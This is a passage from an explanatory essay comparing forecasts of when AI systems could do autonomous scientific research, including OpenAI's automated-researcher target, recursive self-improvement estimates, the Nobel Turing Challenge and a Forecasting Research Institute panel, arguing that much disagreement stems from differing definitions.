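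| Nobel Turing Challenge | 2050 | AI systems can automate Nobel-quality discoveries | Not necessarily |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes, by implication |

OpenAI's target has become harder to interpret. When the company announced it in 2025, The Decoder described a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing research done under human supervision. Fortune (2026) wrote in its coverage that the system could set its own research questions, but OpenAI didn't promise this in its announcement. A system that runs a three-month project on a question from its supervisor could meet the target as OpenAI now states it, but would be at level 4 at most.

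Clark's odds cover more of what scientists do. An AI that built its successor with no human involvement would have to decide which weaknesses to fix and which ideas to test. But it would start with the goal of making a more capable model, and with benchmarks that measure progress towards that goal. It would be choosing problems within a field that people had chosen, where many results are quick to score. Success there wouldn't show whether the same system could recognise an important question in ecology.

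In the newest forecast, also about AI research, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* takes METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. thezvi acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that progress may hit a bottleneck. METR measured how quickly models improved on well-defined tasks while people directed the research, so the extrapolation assumes that AI will also take over directing it.

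King writes that progress towards the Nobel Turing Challenge is "ahead of schedule", but this is hard to check because his milestones have no dates. Even if the 2050 goal were reached 15 years early, that would be in 2035. A system might also meet the challenge without open-ended autonomy. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to two of the people behind AlphaFold, which works only on a problem that people specified. A closed-loop laboratory that made an equally important discovery could meet the challenge as King words it and still be at level 3.

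The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had the most demanding definition. A system would have to outperform nearly all scientists at their whole job, including choosing problems, and also outperform lawyers, accountants and everyone else who works mainly at a desk. An excellent autonomous mathematician could therefore appear many years before the panel's date. The panel thought there was a 20% chance that most of its members wouldn't agree that a system meeting the definition existed before 2100. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

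The early forecasts therefore mostly concern research whose purpose is already set, and the only forecast that clearly includes a scientist's full judgement has a median near 2050. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these differences in definition. Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to run month-long projects in 2028 and people to still be choosing most of the important questions in 2040. Alex Davies, who helps lead Google DeepMind's work on AI for mathematics, can imagine a future roughly like this, in which machines make the discoveries and mathematicians try to understand them and decide what to ask next.
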